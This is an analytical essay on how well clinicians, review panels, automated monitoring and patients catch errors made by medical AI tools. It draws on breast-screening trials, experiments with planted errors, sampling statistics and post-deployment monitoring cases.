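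Some of the same researchers then instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 American doctors who used it. Their average score was 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the doctor or the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group of doctors who used it. Presenting the advice better seems to have recovered most of the benefit that doctors had been losing, without a newer model.

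However, written cases favour the model, because somebody has already questioned the patient, picked out the relevant facts and typed them up in order. In a clinic, a doctor who disagrees with the model may have noticed that the patient is short of breath just from crossing the room. Experiments of this kind would count her disagreement as an error, because the written case doesn't mention the breathlessness.

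It can also take years to learn whether a clinician was wrong to overrule an AI tool. In August 2025, Diagnostic Imaging reported on research by van Winkel and colleagues into breast cancers that an AI system had detected and radiologists had missed. Some of the women with these cancers were diagnosed only between screenings or at a later screening. The researchers suggest that longer follow-up can show that some AI warnings mattered, even though they first looked like false alarms because no radiologist agreed with them. A study that uses the radiologists' verdict as its reference would underestimate f.

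### Breast screening with AI

The best evidence in favour of clinicians working with AI comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can compare AI-supported reading with this demanding standard and follow the women afterwards.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*) scored each examination from 1 to 10 and supported radiologists in detecting cancers. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

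*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gave the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear, and so include cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group, according to *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026).

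AusDoc's headline about a 12% cut overstates the result. The confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The trial did establish that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers set in advance. That is still impressive, since most of the women had one reader instead of two. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out that the trial used one AI system in one country, with radiologists of moderate to high experience.

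The German PRAIM study was larger but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The German company Vara, which employs some of the study's authors, supplied the software and updated its AI models three times during the study. The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software.

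Vara's software put a "normal" tag on examinations it rated highly unsuspicious, and radiologists could see the tag before they started reading. For examinations it rated highly suspicious, the software had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the mammogram without help, and an alert marking the suspicious area appeared only if she judged the mammogram clear. She could then change her mind or reject the alert.

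Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that the radiologists would otherwise have missed. After statistical correction, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and with AI they called slightly fewer women back for further tests. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many of those women had cancer.

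Some radiologists used Vara's viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and weight the data to correct for this, and several checks supported the new method. The gain was one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. About 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become dangerous, so some of the gain may be overdiagnosis.

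In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven across the whole AI group. In the formula's terms, f was roughly 1.2%, and d will remain unknown until follow-up reveals the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The radiologists' check therefore found a few more cancers but also led to many unnecessary recalls. A woman whose cancer was among the twenty would probably think the check worthwhile, but a health service short of radiologists might not.

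Spanish researchers have since tried this in a prospective study of 31,301 women. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues had radiologists skip the low-risk examinations, which made up two-thirds of all examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

### Why the screening results look better

The experiments and the screening studies do not contradict each other. Dratsch, Biro and Qazi measured what doctors did with wrong output, while MASAI and PRAIM measured how patients fared across all the output, most of which was right. A tool that finds cancers doctors would have missed can improve patients' outcomes overall even if the doctors catch few of its errors.

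The error rates also differed greatly. In the experiments, between 22% and 50% of the outputs that doctors might see contained a planted error. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. Undetected cancers would make the real error rate higher, but still far lower than in the experiments. Radiologists may well have relaxed over the normal tags, but with so few errors to find, any inattention did little visible damage. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those that the software left untagged.

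The safety net reversed the usual roles, because the radiologist formed her own opinion first and the software then checked it. When an alert was wrong, she had to look again at one area of an image she had just read, which is easier than wondering what a reassuring message might have left out. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other still read independently. If either reader was suspicious, the radiologists held a conference before recalling the woman. The doctors in Biro's study had no colleague reading the same draft.

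MASAI's radiologists had the AI's support during their reading and also did well, so reading first cannot be the whole explanation. They were specialists doing a familiar task, and the software directed more of their attention to the examinations most likely to show cancer. They could also reject bad suggestions. A September 2025 report in Diagnostic Imaging describes an AI system that produced many more false positives than radiologists at its lower warning threshold. The researchers warned that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt they had to act on every warning.

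These results support having an ophthalmologist at the eye clinic read each photograph and then see an alert if the program disagrees. They offer much less support for relying on a family doctor who receives a result of "no disease" and lacks the training and time to question it.

### Loss of skill

Even a good reviewer may lose skill by routinely agreeing with a machine. In 2025, researchers in Poland found that endoscopists detected precancerous growths less often during colonoscopies without AI after their centres had started using it for other patients than they had before. Medical Economics cites this loss of skill as already documented.

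Critics replied that the study was observational. Nobody had randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI, and the patients or the workload might have changed in the same period. A tired endoscopist with more patients to see finds fewer growths, whether or not she has used AI. The study is a reason to measure doctors' unaided performance regularly, but it can't establish how much skill they lost because of AI or whether they would recover it.

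The possibility matters because effective review appears to depend on skill. *Algor-ethics* (Montomoli, Bitondo and colleagues, 2024), an article about AI in intensive care, cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors with more expertise in the task were better at noticing poor advice. Dratsch's results and the brain-scan study suggest the same. If the retina program makes ophthalmologists less practised at reading photographs, d will fall even if they are as conscientious as ever. Trainees may be worse off, since those who have always had the program's answer beside the photograph may never acquire the skill.

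Montomoli and colleagues also cite evidence that people keep repeating an AI system's bias after they stop using it. Some doctors could therefore keep making a faulty program's mistakes after their clinic has withdrawn it.

### What might make review work better

Legislators and regulators favour explanations over other remedies. Jabbour and colleagues tested them by showing half of the clinicians in their study image-based explanations alongside the model's predictions. With the biased model, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline without explanations and 9.1 points below it with them. The 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a small loss to a gain of 7.2 points. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what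 it is meant to communicate. An image that highlights the lungs looks like a reasonable explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

Other kinds of explanation may still help. If a program lists the blood results behind its suggestion, for example, a doctor can check each one against the record. But a maker who offers an explanation as a safeguard should have to show that it helps doctors find errors, not just that doctors like it.

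The evidence on training is also discouraging. The doctors in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of training, much more than most hospital staff are likely to get, and they still followed wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. More specific training might work better, for example an hour with forty photographs that the retina program got wrong.

A confidence display has produced the clearest benefit so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived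 from the average of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Because the display combined two cues, the trial can't show which of them worked. The traffic light also used three other models to check the first. Those models had a good chance of spotting an error that researchers had inserted by hand, because they were unlikely to make the same error. The tool's own errors may be harder to spot. If all the models learned the same outdated guideline, for example, the light could be green for a wrong recommendation. A clinic would need to test the display on the tool's own errors.

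The case for asking doctors to decide before they see the AI's answer rests more on reasoning than on evidence. PRAIM's safety net alerted doctors only after they had done their own reading, but the study had no group that saw the alerts first, so it couldn't compare the two orders. In a trial by Everett and colleagues that did compare them, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first. The difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect gaps of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

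That result doesn't settle whether doctors should answer before seeing the AI's analysis, because the AI in this trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. Doctors gain by following good advice, so seeing it early should help. The argument for answering first applies when the advice is bad. Among doctors who had answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Most of the drops were a single point, but in each of those 12 cases the doctor had given a better answer before consulting the AI, which could be detected only because the doctor had answered first.

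Everett and colleagues also found a flaw in their own procedure. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when the doctor answered first, it had access to her answer. In 48% of the sampled cases, the AI's list then included all three of her initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation is partly counting her own opinion twice. A language model that reads the doctor's notes has the same problem, but the retina program does not, because it receives only the photograph.

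Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's output may still become overconfident afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. A resident who misread a mammogram in the same way as the AI could therefore become more confident in the mistake.

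A clinic could at least measure how well its own doctors check AI results by planting test errors. The retina clinic could occasionally include a photograph of an eye that a specialist has already diagnosed as diseased, attach a false "no disease" result, and see whether the ophthalmologist objects. It would have to reveal the test before anything entered a patient's record. Doctors who expected tests might also stay more alert, because errors would no longer be so rare. The trials described here used planted errors to measure doctors' performance, but none tested whether planting errors regularly keeps doctors vigilant in ordinary work.

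With about ninety such tests, a clinic could estimate a detection rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. A doctor who reads photographs of forty eyes a day, one in every hundred of them a test, would need most of a year to complete ninety. A group of doctors could get there sooner by pooling their results, but the average might hide a doctor who never looks at the photographs. The clinic would also need to include AI results known to be correct and count how many the doctors reject, because otherwise it might reward doctors for objecting to everything.

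## Whether reviewing a sample of cases can reveal a faulty tool

A human-warranty panel on Gruson's schedule reads twenty or thirty records every two or three months. Its members have some advantages over the doctor in the clinic, since they can spend ten minutes on a photograph, compare it with others and sometimes find out what happened to the patient afterwards. But they see only a small share of the program's results, so they may never see a case that shows a serious fault, and they may not recognise the fault if they do.

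### How many records it takes

Suppose the panel draws fifty of the retina program's results at random and finds no error. If the program were wrong about 6% of eyes, the chance of drawing fifty correct results would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. By the usual convention, which accepts a 5% risk of being misled, the panel can therefore rule out error rates above about 6%, but not lower ones. For a sample of *n* records without errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so after thirty such records the program could still have an error rate of almost 10%.

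The same reasoning gives the number of records a panel needs to find a fault. If the program is wrong about a share *p* of cases, the chance of at least one error among *n* random records is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records contain an error, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A 1% error rate can be serious. If one eye in ten is diseased and the program misses a tenth of the diseased eyes, 1% of all records contain missed disease.

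The figure of 299 holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, they need 598 records. Half is a plausible guess, since the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected about 45% of wrong suggestions, though a panel has more time. The panel needs still more records if the fault affects only some patients. Suppose the program misjudges 1% of eyes photographed with an old camera that the clinic uses for a tenth of its patients. Only about one in ten randomly drawn records could then reveal the fault, so the panel needs about ten times as many.

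The table converts these numbers into time, using the fastest and slowest pace that Gruson suggested.

| Fault | Random records for a 95% chance of seeing one error | Time at 180 records a year | Time at 80 records a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 10% of cases | 29 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Wrong in 1% of cases | 299 | 20 months | 3.7 years |
| Wrong in 1% of cases, reviewers recognise half | 598 | 3.3 years | 7.5 years |
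| Wrong in 1% of cases within a tenth of patients | 2,995 | 17 years | 37 years |

Drift is harder to detect than a single error, because the panel has to notice that errors have become more common. Suppose the program's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, and a panel that reads thirty records per meeting treats three or more errors as a warning. The panel would get a warning at 59% of meetings after the change, but also at 19% of meetings before it.

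In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists asks British imaging departments to audit their AI tools and choose their own sample sizes based on risk and workload. In the college's example, the rate of disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which prompts a closer look. By the standard formula, each audit would need about 325 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large.

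### What reviewers notice

Radiologists and pathologists have long checked each other's work by sampling. In random peer review, a second doctor re-reads some of a colleague's past cases and records any disagreement. The errors are made by doctors rather than an AI tool, but the task is similar to that of a panel reviewing a sample of the tool's cases.

The error rate that reviewers report depends heavily on who they are. *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* reports that radiologists in a large private practice reviewed 29,044 randomly selected readings and recorded a clinically significant discrepancy in 0.42%. *Image interpretation discrepancy rates measured by external peer review* (2013) reports a significant error rate of 3.5% when an outside panel of experienced academics reviewed more than 12,600 readings from five other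 group practices. The definitions differed, and the quality of the readings may also have differed. But if the true rate was 3.5% in both places, the in-house reviewers recorded only about one significant error in eight. A panel that caught errors at that rate would need about 2,500 random records to have a 95% chance of noticing a 1% error rate, compared with 299 for a panel that caught every error.

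The design of the review also affects how many errors it finds. Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019), in *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, studied a tool that chose cases at random inside the radiologists' image viewer and hid the name of the colleague under review. Among radiologists who adopted it, the average rate of significant discrepancies rose from 0.19% to 0.93%. Those who did not adopt it reported none before or after its introduction. The study covered one institution, and each section of the department chose whether to take part, so the tool may not account for the whole increase. Still, it seems unlikely that the radiologists under review were making five times as many errors as before.

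A review may also look reassuring only because its sample was small. O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, report no discrepancies in 385 mammograms. In the control group of the Swedish MASAI trial, 1.76 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings. At that rate, 385 women would include fewer than one such case on average, and some of those cancers would not have been visible on the mammogram.

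A panel needs a reference answer before it can count errors. The Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and otherwise accepts the radiologist's report or a later scan. When the only reference is opinion, experts will sometimes disagree. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* explains that RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's widely used peer-review scheme, has been criticised for poor agreement between reviewers and for letting them know whose work they are judging. In Moscow, where experts reviewed 23,199 randomly chosen scans, organisers sent alleged significant discrepancies to a second expert, and to a third if the first two disagreed (*Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*).

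Such a second look matters most when the tool is good, for the same reason that case-by-case review can add errors to a good tool's results. If a tool is wrong in 1% of eyes, and reviewers recognise half of its errors but wrongly object to 2% of its correct results, they will report about 25 errors in 1,000 eyes. About 20 of those will be the reviewers' own mistakes. If the panel sent its list straight to the maker, most of the cases engineers were asked to fix would be ones the tool had got right.

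Knowing the outcome can bias reviewers, just as seeing the program's answer can. Someone who knows that the patient later lost her sight may see a haemorrhage in a smudge that no careful reader would have called disease at the time. The outcome is good evidence of whether the program was wrong, but knowing it makes the error look more obvious than it was. Panel members could first read each photograph alone and write down an answer, then see the program's result, and learn the outcome last. This takes a few minutes and would give the panel a record of how often its members disagree.

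### Choosing the cases most likely to be wrong

A panel can find more errors in the same time if it chooses which cases to read rather than sampling at random. It could read cases where the doctor and the program disagreed, where the patient did badly, or where the program was built with little data from the patient's group. To look for the old camera's fault, it could draw 299 records from that camera instead of 2,995 from the whole clinic.

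According to AHRQ's *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, pathologists at one institution re-read nearly 7,500 random cases over five years and found errors in 2.6%, including 27 major errors, which were likely to change treatment. They then reviewed 380 consecutive cases from five areas where diagnosis is difficult and found errors in 13.2%, including 12 major ones. The focused review found one major error for every 32 cases read, compared with one for every 278 in the random review. Much of the gain came from choosing the right areas, because major error rates ranged from zero in two of the five areas to 6% in the worst.

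In the radiology department studied by Jason Itri and colleagues, a year of random review covered nearly 1,700 cases and found 44 minor discrepancies and nothing worse. In another year, radiologists instead submitted errors they had come across, producing 190 cases, 94 of them significant and 36 major. The two results are not directly comparable, because the radiologists submitted cases they knew contained errors, but Radiology Business presents them as a victory for non-random review. Both results could be accurate in a department that reads many tens of thousands of scans a year. For teaching and repair, though, 130 known serious errors are far more useful than 1,700 records with almost nothing wrong.

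A targeted sample doesn't give the overall error rate, because it is drawn from the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Suppose the ophthalmologist records her own reading of 10,000 eyes before seeing the program's, and they disagree about 200. The panel reads 100 of the disagreements and judges the program wrong in 40. At that rate, the program would have made about 80 errors across all 200 disagreements, which is under 1% of the 10,000 eyes.

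The panel could add a random sample of 100 from the 9,800 eyes on which doctor and program agreed. If it finds no errors, it can still rule out only error rates above about 3%, so both could have misjudged as many as 290 eyes. Most of the uncertainty is in the cases that nobody questioned. Gruson was right to want random cases as well as possible adverse events, but a panel needs to count the two separately and record how many of each existed in total. If it has changed its selection criteria since the last meeting, it can't treat a rise in the errors it finds as drift.

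Disagreements are useful only if the clinician formed an independent opinion. If the ophthalmologist usually accepts the program's reports, the cases in which automation bias did the most harm will be recorded as agreements. A breast-screening service in Birmingham avoided this by running an AI reader silently for eight months alongside its usual two human readers, then reviewing the cases on which the AI and the humans differed, according to the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). But the review would still have missed any cancer that both the software and the humans had missed.

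The method does not work for tools that act without a doctor, because there is no doctor to disagree with them. For software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. It says incident reports are not enough because staff report so few problems with medical devices.

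### Faults that begin between meetings

If the retina program goes wrong the day after a quarterly meeting, the panel can't see the problem for three months. At forty eyes a day, five days a week, the clinic would handle about 2,600 eyes in that time.

A software update can also make the panel's earlier work irrelevant. Vara updated its models three times during the German PRAIM study, which lasted about twenty months. A panel reading 180 records a year would have seen roughly 75 from each version, enough to rule out only error rates above about 4%. It could have pooled the versions only by assuming that the updates made no difference.

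Updates to other equipment can matter just as much. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software tripled the AI tool's recall rate, so that it flagged nearly half of all examinations, although the AI had not changed. Staff recalibrated the AI's threshold to suit the new images, and the recall rate returned to the expected level. Anyone counting flags would have noticed the increase within days. More recently, Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold when researchers tested it at 12 National Health Service sites without letting it affect care, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports.

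After an update, a clinic can test the old and new versions of a tool on the same stored images. Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* describes researchers doing this on 110 scans with two versions of an American tool that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. A panel could then read only the cases in which the two versions disagreed, which is far more efficient than waiting for the new version to make enough mistakes to reveal a fault.

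Most monitoring has to be automated to keep up with the number of cases. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 AI tools it built itself, which process more than 10,000 jobs a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff traced a fault in one that outlines arteries in the head and neck. During 2024, it increasingly failed to produce any result. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one at a time, but each looked unique, and nobody could see a pattern.

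At the annual review, staff pooled the failures and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners. The tool failed because these scanners often produced larger images and thinner slices than it had been built for, not because of the scanners themselves. The department stopped sending it such images while its engineers developed a new model. This was drift caused by new equipment. The failures were obvious to everyone who encountered them, but finding the cause required comparing many cases, using technical data that a panel reading patient records would not normally have.

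Weekly counts helped Cook and colleagues catch two other tools that had silently stopped. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, so the hospital's software no longer passed it to the tool. A panel that samples a tool's results would miss this fault, because there would be no results to sample.

People who watch a tool every day can still miss some of its faults. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard for recording every use of a medical AI tool with its inputs, its output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. The team tried it at the University Hospital of Bern, on a model that warns intensive-care staff of failing circulation or breathing. Doctors had complained of too many alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those.

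The log also showed a problem that nobody at the bedside had reported. The model's risk score fell as a patient's last laboratory test grew older, from 0.18 when the test was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. This happened even in patients whose condition worsened within the next eight hours. The model had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A panel reading one of these records would have seen a low score and a patient with no recent tests, which looks reassuring. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but their analysis excluded the periods with missing measurements, where it was strongest.

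At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions from a model that estimates whether patients will miss appointments. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of evening appointments, but they missed 58%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records. A random sample of 180 records, as many as Gruson's busiest panel reviewed in a year, would have had about a one-in-eight chance of including at least one, and nobody had a particular reason to target them. A diagnostic tool could also fail on a group this small, and a missed diagnosis matters more than a missed appointment.

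Automated monitoring also has weaknesses. In Bern, the gap in accuracy between men and women briefly crossed the warning line in February 2026, probably because some time periods contained very few patients. The small groups that a panel cannot judge reliably can thus also set off false alarms in software. Most quick checks don't measure accuracy. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, who worked for a company that makes such software, compared the spread of scores at four American centres with a reference pattern. The match was close, and they concluded that the tool was behaving as expected. But if the retina program began to miss small haemorrhages and to flag specks of dust equally often, the spread of its scores might not change. To detect those errors, somebody would still have to find out which eyes were diseased.

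Those answers are hard to get. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) notes that radiologists often resist verifying AI results as they work, and examines whether a group of language models could supply the reference answers. But if the models rely on radiologists' reports, they can't identify a finding that the radiologist missed.

Many hospitals do little monitoring. In 2024, 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a surveillance plan. Reviewing thirty records a quarter is an improvement for a hospital that would otherwise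 check nothing.

### Problems that suit a panel

A panel is good at finding faults that recur often and that its members can recognise. If one record in ten contains such a fault, a random sample of 30 records will include at least one example 96% of the time. The Bern alarms were a fault of this kind, and so is a program's repeated rejection of photographs from one camera. A panel is poor at finding an error that occurs once in 500 cases, or one that looks like a normal result until someone sorts thousands of records by how old the blood test was.

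People also have to explain what the counts mean. At Mayo, a weekly chart showed far more use of one tool than expected. Staff learned by talking to the new user responsible that this person had been approving results from the wrong tool, so they improved the training materials. In a trial of MedLog with 15 tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, clinicians ignored alerts more often when patients were most severely ill. They may have been tired of the alerts, or may already have known how ill the patients were. Asking the nurses might reveal the reason, which could not be determined from the log.

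Other problems involve values as well as facts, such as how to balance needless referrals against missed disease, or whether to prefer a slightly less accurate program because it works equally well for everyone. A panel doesn't need a representative sample to argue usefully about such questions, because even one record can start the discussion.

The eye clinic could therefore leave the routine counts to software. The panel could choose most of its thirty records from patients who did badly and cases that looked odd in those counts, adding a few random cases to keep members from expecting an error in every file. It should meet early after an update or a change of camera. If it finds nothing wrong, its minutes should state how many records it read and how it chose them, so that no one mistakes the result for a measured error rate.

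## What patients can check

Under the WHO's definition, human warranty includes patients in evaluating a tool, which neither a doctor's sign-off nor an accuracy test requires. At the eye clinic, a patient could help decide, before the retina program goes into use, how many needless referrals are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. She could also sit on the panel that reviews past cases. She could read her own notes, or a summary that software wrote for her, and point out mistakes. If the program harmed her, she could report it.

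Patients can only make a tool safer by finding faults if they know something that doctors and engineers don't. Without that knowledge, their approval won't reduce how much disease the tool misses, but it may make the clinic's use of the tool more legitimate, because the people who bear the risk have agreed to it.

### Patients expect their doctors to check

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 US focus groups with 87 people, held between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants generally liked the idea of medical AI, but they expected their clinicians to protect them from its mistakes. Most felt strongly that an algorithm should not act alone. None of them knew of AI having affected their own care, so they were discussing it hypothetically.

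Patients still say much the same now that chatbots are familiar. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient and family councils at nine hospital sites in one American network. Asked whether AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions, the members gave an average answer of 1.38 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted the clinician to have the final say. In Northern Ireland, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026), in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, interviewed seven members of the public, who trusted clinicians to use any tool as long as a person oversaw it. One compared AI to a colleague whom the doctor might consult, and saw no need for patients to consent to its use. People with dementia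 and their carers, interviewed for *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, also wanted a professional to approve AI advice about their medicines.

Human warranty has a problem when patients and clinicians rely on each other's checks. Suppose two patients on the panel approve the retina program because an ophthalmologist looks at every photograph. The ophthalmologist may trust the program partly because a panel with patients on it has approved it, and nobody has measured how much disease the program misses. The patients have reasonably stated the conditions on which they accept the program, but their approval isn't an independent check of how well it works.

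Patients may also trust the doctor too much, given that the doctors in Biro's experiment missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a clinician's involvement may increase patients' trust, and notes that patients often can't see how well a tool performs or what data its makers trained it on. A doctor's presence could therefore reassure patients whether or not she catches any errors.

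Stein and colleagues conclude from their interviews that doctors should tell patients when AI is involved in their care, but need not tell them each time the doctor disagrees with it. Doctors already reconcile conflicting scans and blood tests without explaining each conflict, and a full list of disagreements would probably worry people more than it helped them. But if the retina program flags an eye as diseased and the ophthalmologist dismisses the warning, a patient who isn't told won't know to ask for a second opinion. Patients who want the doctor to decide may therefore lack the information they would need to question her decision.

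The people in Richardson's focus groups wanted protection, but they also wanted to be able to dispute and correct an AI tool's recommendations. Some had found false entries in their medical records, and one worried that an AI tool would learn from such entries as if they were facts.

### Mistakes that patients recognise

The largest study of patients finding errors predates AI-written notes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems that let them read their doctors' notes online. Of 22,889 people who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those considered it somewhat or very serious. The very serious mistakes most often concerned a diagnosis, the patient's medical history, or medicines and allergies. Twenty-three people reported finding another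 patient's information in their notes, and twelve reported that left and right had been confused.

A reviewing panel would have had almost no chance of spotting some of these mistakes. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain later read in the note that there was no pain in the hand. Other patients noticed discrepancies between two documents. One read in a summary that two lymph nodes contained cancer, but the full pathology report listed three, which changed the treatment. The doctor had read only the summary. If that account is right, the patient did much more than give legitimacy to the doctor's work, because the patient caught a dangerous mistake that a professional had missed.

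Bell and colleagues asked whether people had ever found a mistake, so the 21% doesn't measure the share of mistakes that patients catch. People who had read more notes also had more chances to find one. Nobody checked the reports against the records or counted the mistakes that readers missed, and some reports may reflect a disagreement with the doctor. Only about 22% of the people invited responded, and those who had found a mistake may have been more likely to respond. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients found errors, but the total number of errors was again unknown.

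Patients are much less able to check what an image shows than what a letter says about them. At the eye clinic, a patient can see that the letter to her family doctor gives the wrong type of diabetes or names the wrong eye. If the ophthalmologist showed her the photograph, though, she probably couldn't tell a small haemorrhage from a speck of dust. Her symptoms help a little, but early retinopathy often causes none, and the program's result matters most at that stage.

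Risk scores are just as hard for patients to judge. A patient cannot tell whether her risk of sepsis is 5% or 15%, and she may be too ill to ask. But she can sometimes check the facts that software uses to calculate a score. One respondent to Bell's survey reported being refused a place on a heart and lung transplant list because the record gave the wrong body mass index. Software drawing on that record would have used the same wrong figure, and the patient could have corrected it without understanding the software. A clinic could therefore show patients the few personal facts that a tool relied on, such as weight, medicines and past illnesses, and ask whether they are right.

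### Notes and summaries written by AI

Patients should be well placed to check the work of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes errors in Dutch drafts from a cardiology clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". When another patient described a history of cancer, the scribe added advice to continue chemotherapy. A clinician interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported that a draft had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, an error the patient would recognize at once.

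In these cases clinicians noticed the mistakes. No published study seems to have measured how many such mistakes patients would catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for omissions, invented statements and other errors, but only physicians rated the notes. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* surveyed patients, most of whom found the scribe helpful and wanted their doctor to use it again, but it did not ask them whether the notes were accurate.

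A hospital could combine the two approaches by sending patients their notes, asking them to mark anything wrong, and comparing their answers with a recording of the visit. In France, such a study would need permission to keep the recording for longer, because the official guide tells doctors to delete the audio once they have validated the transcript.

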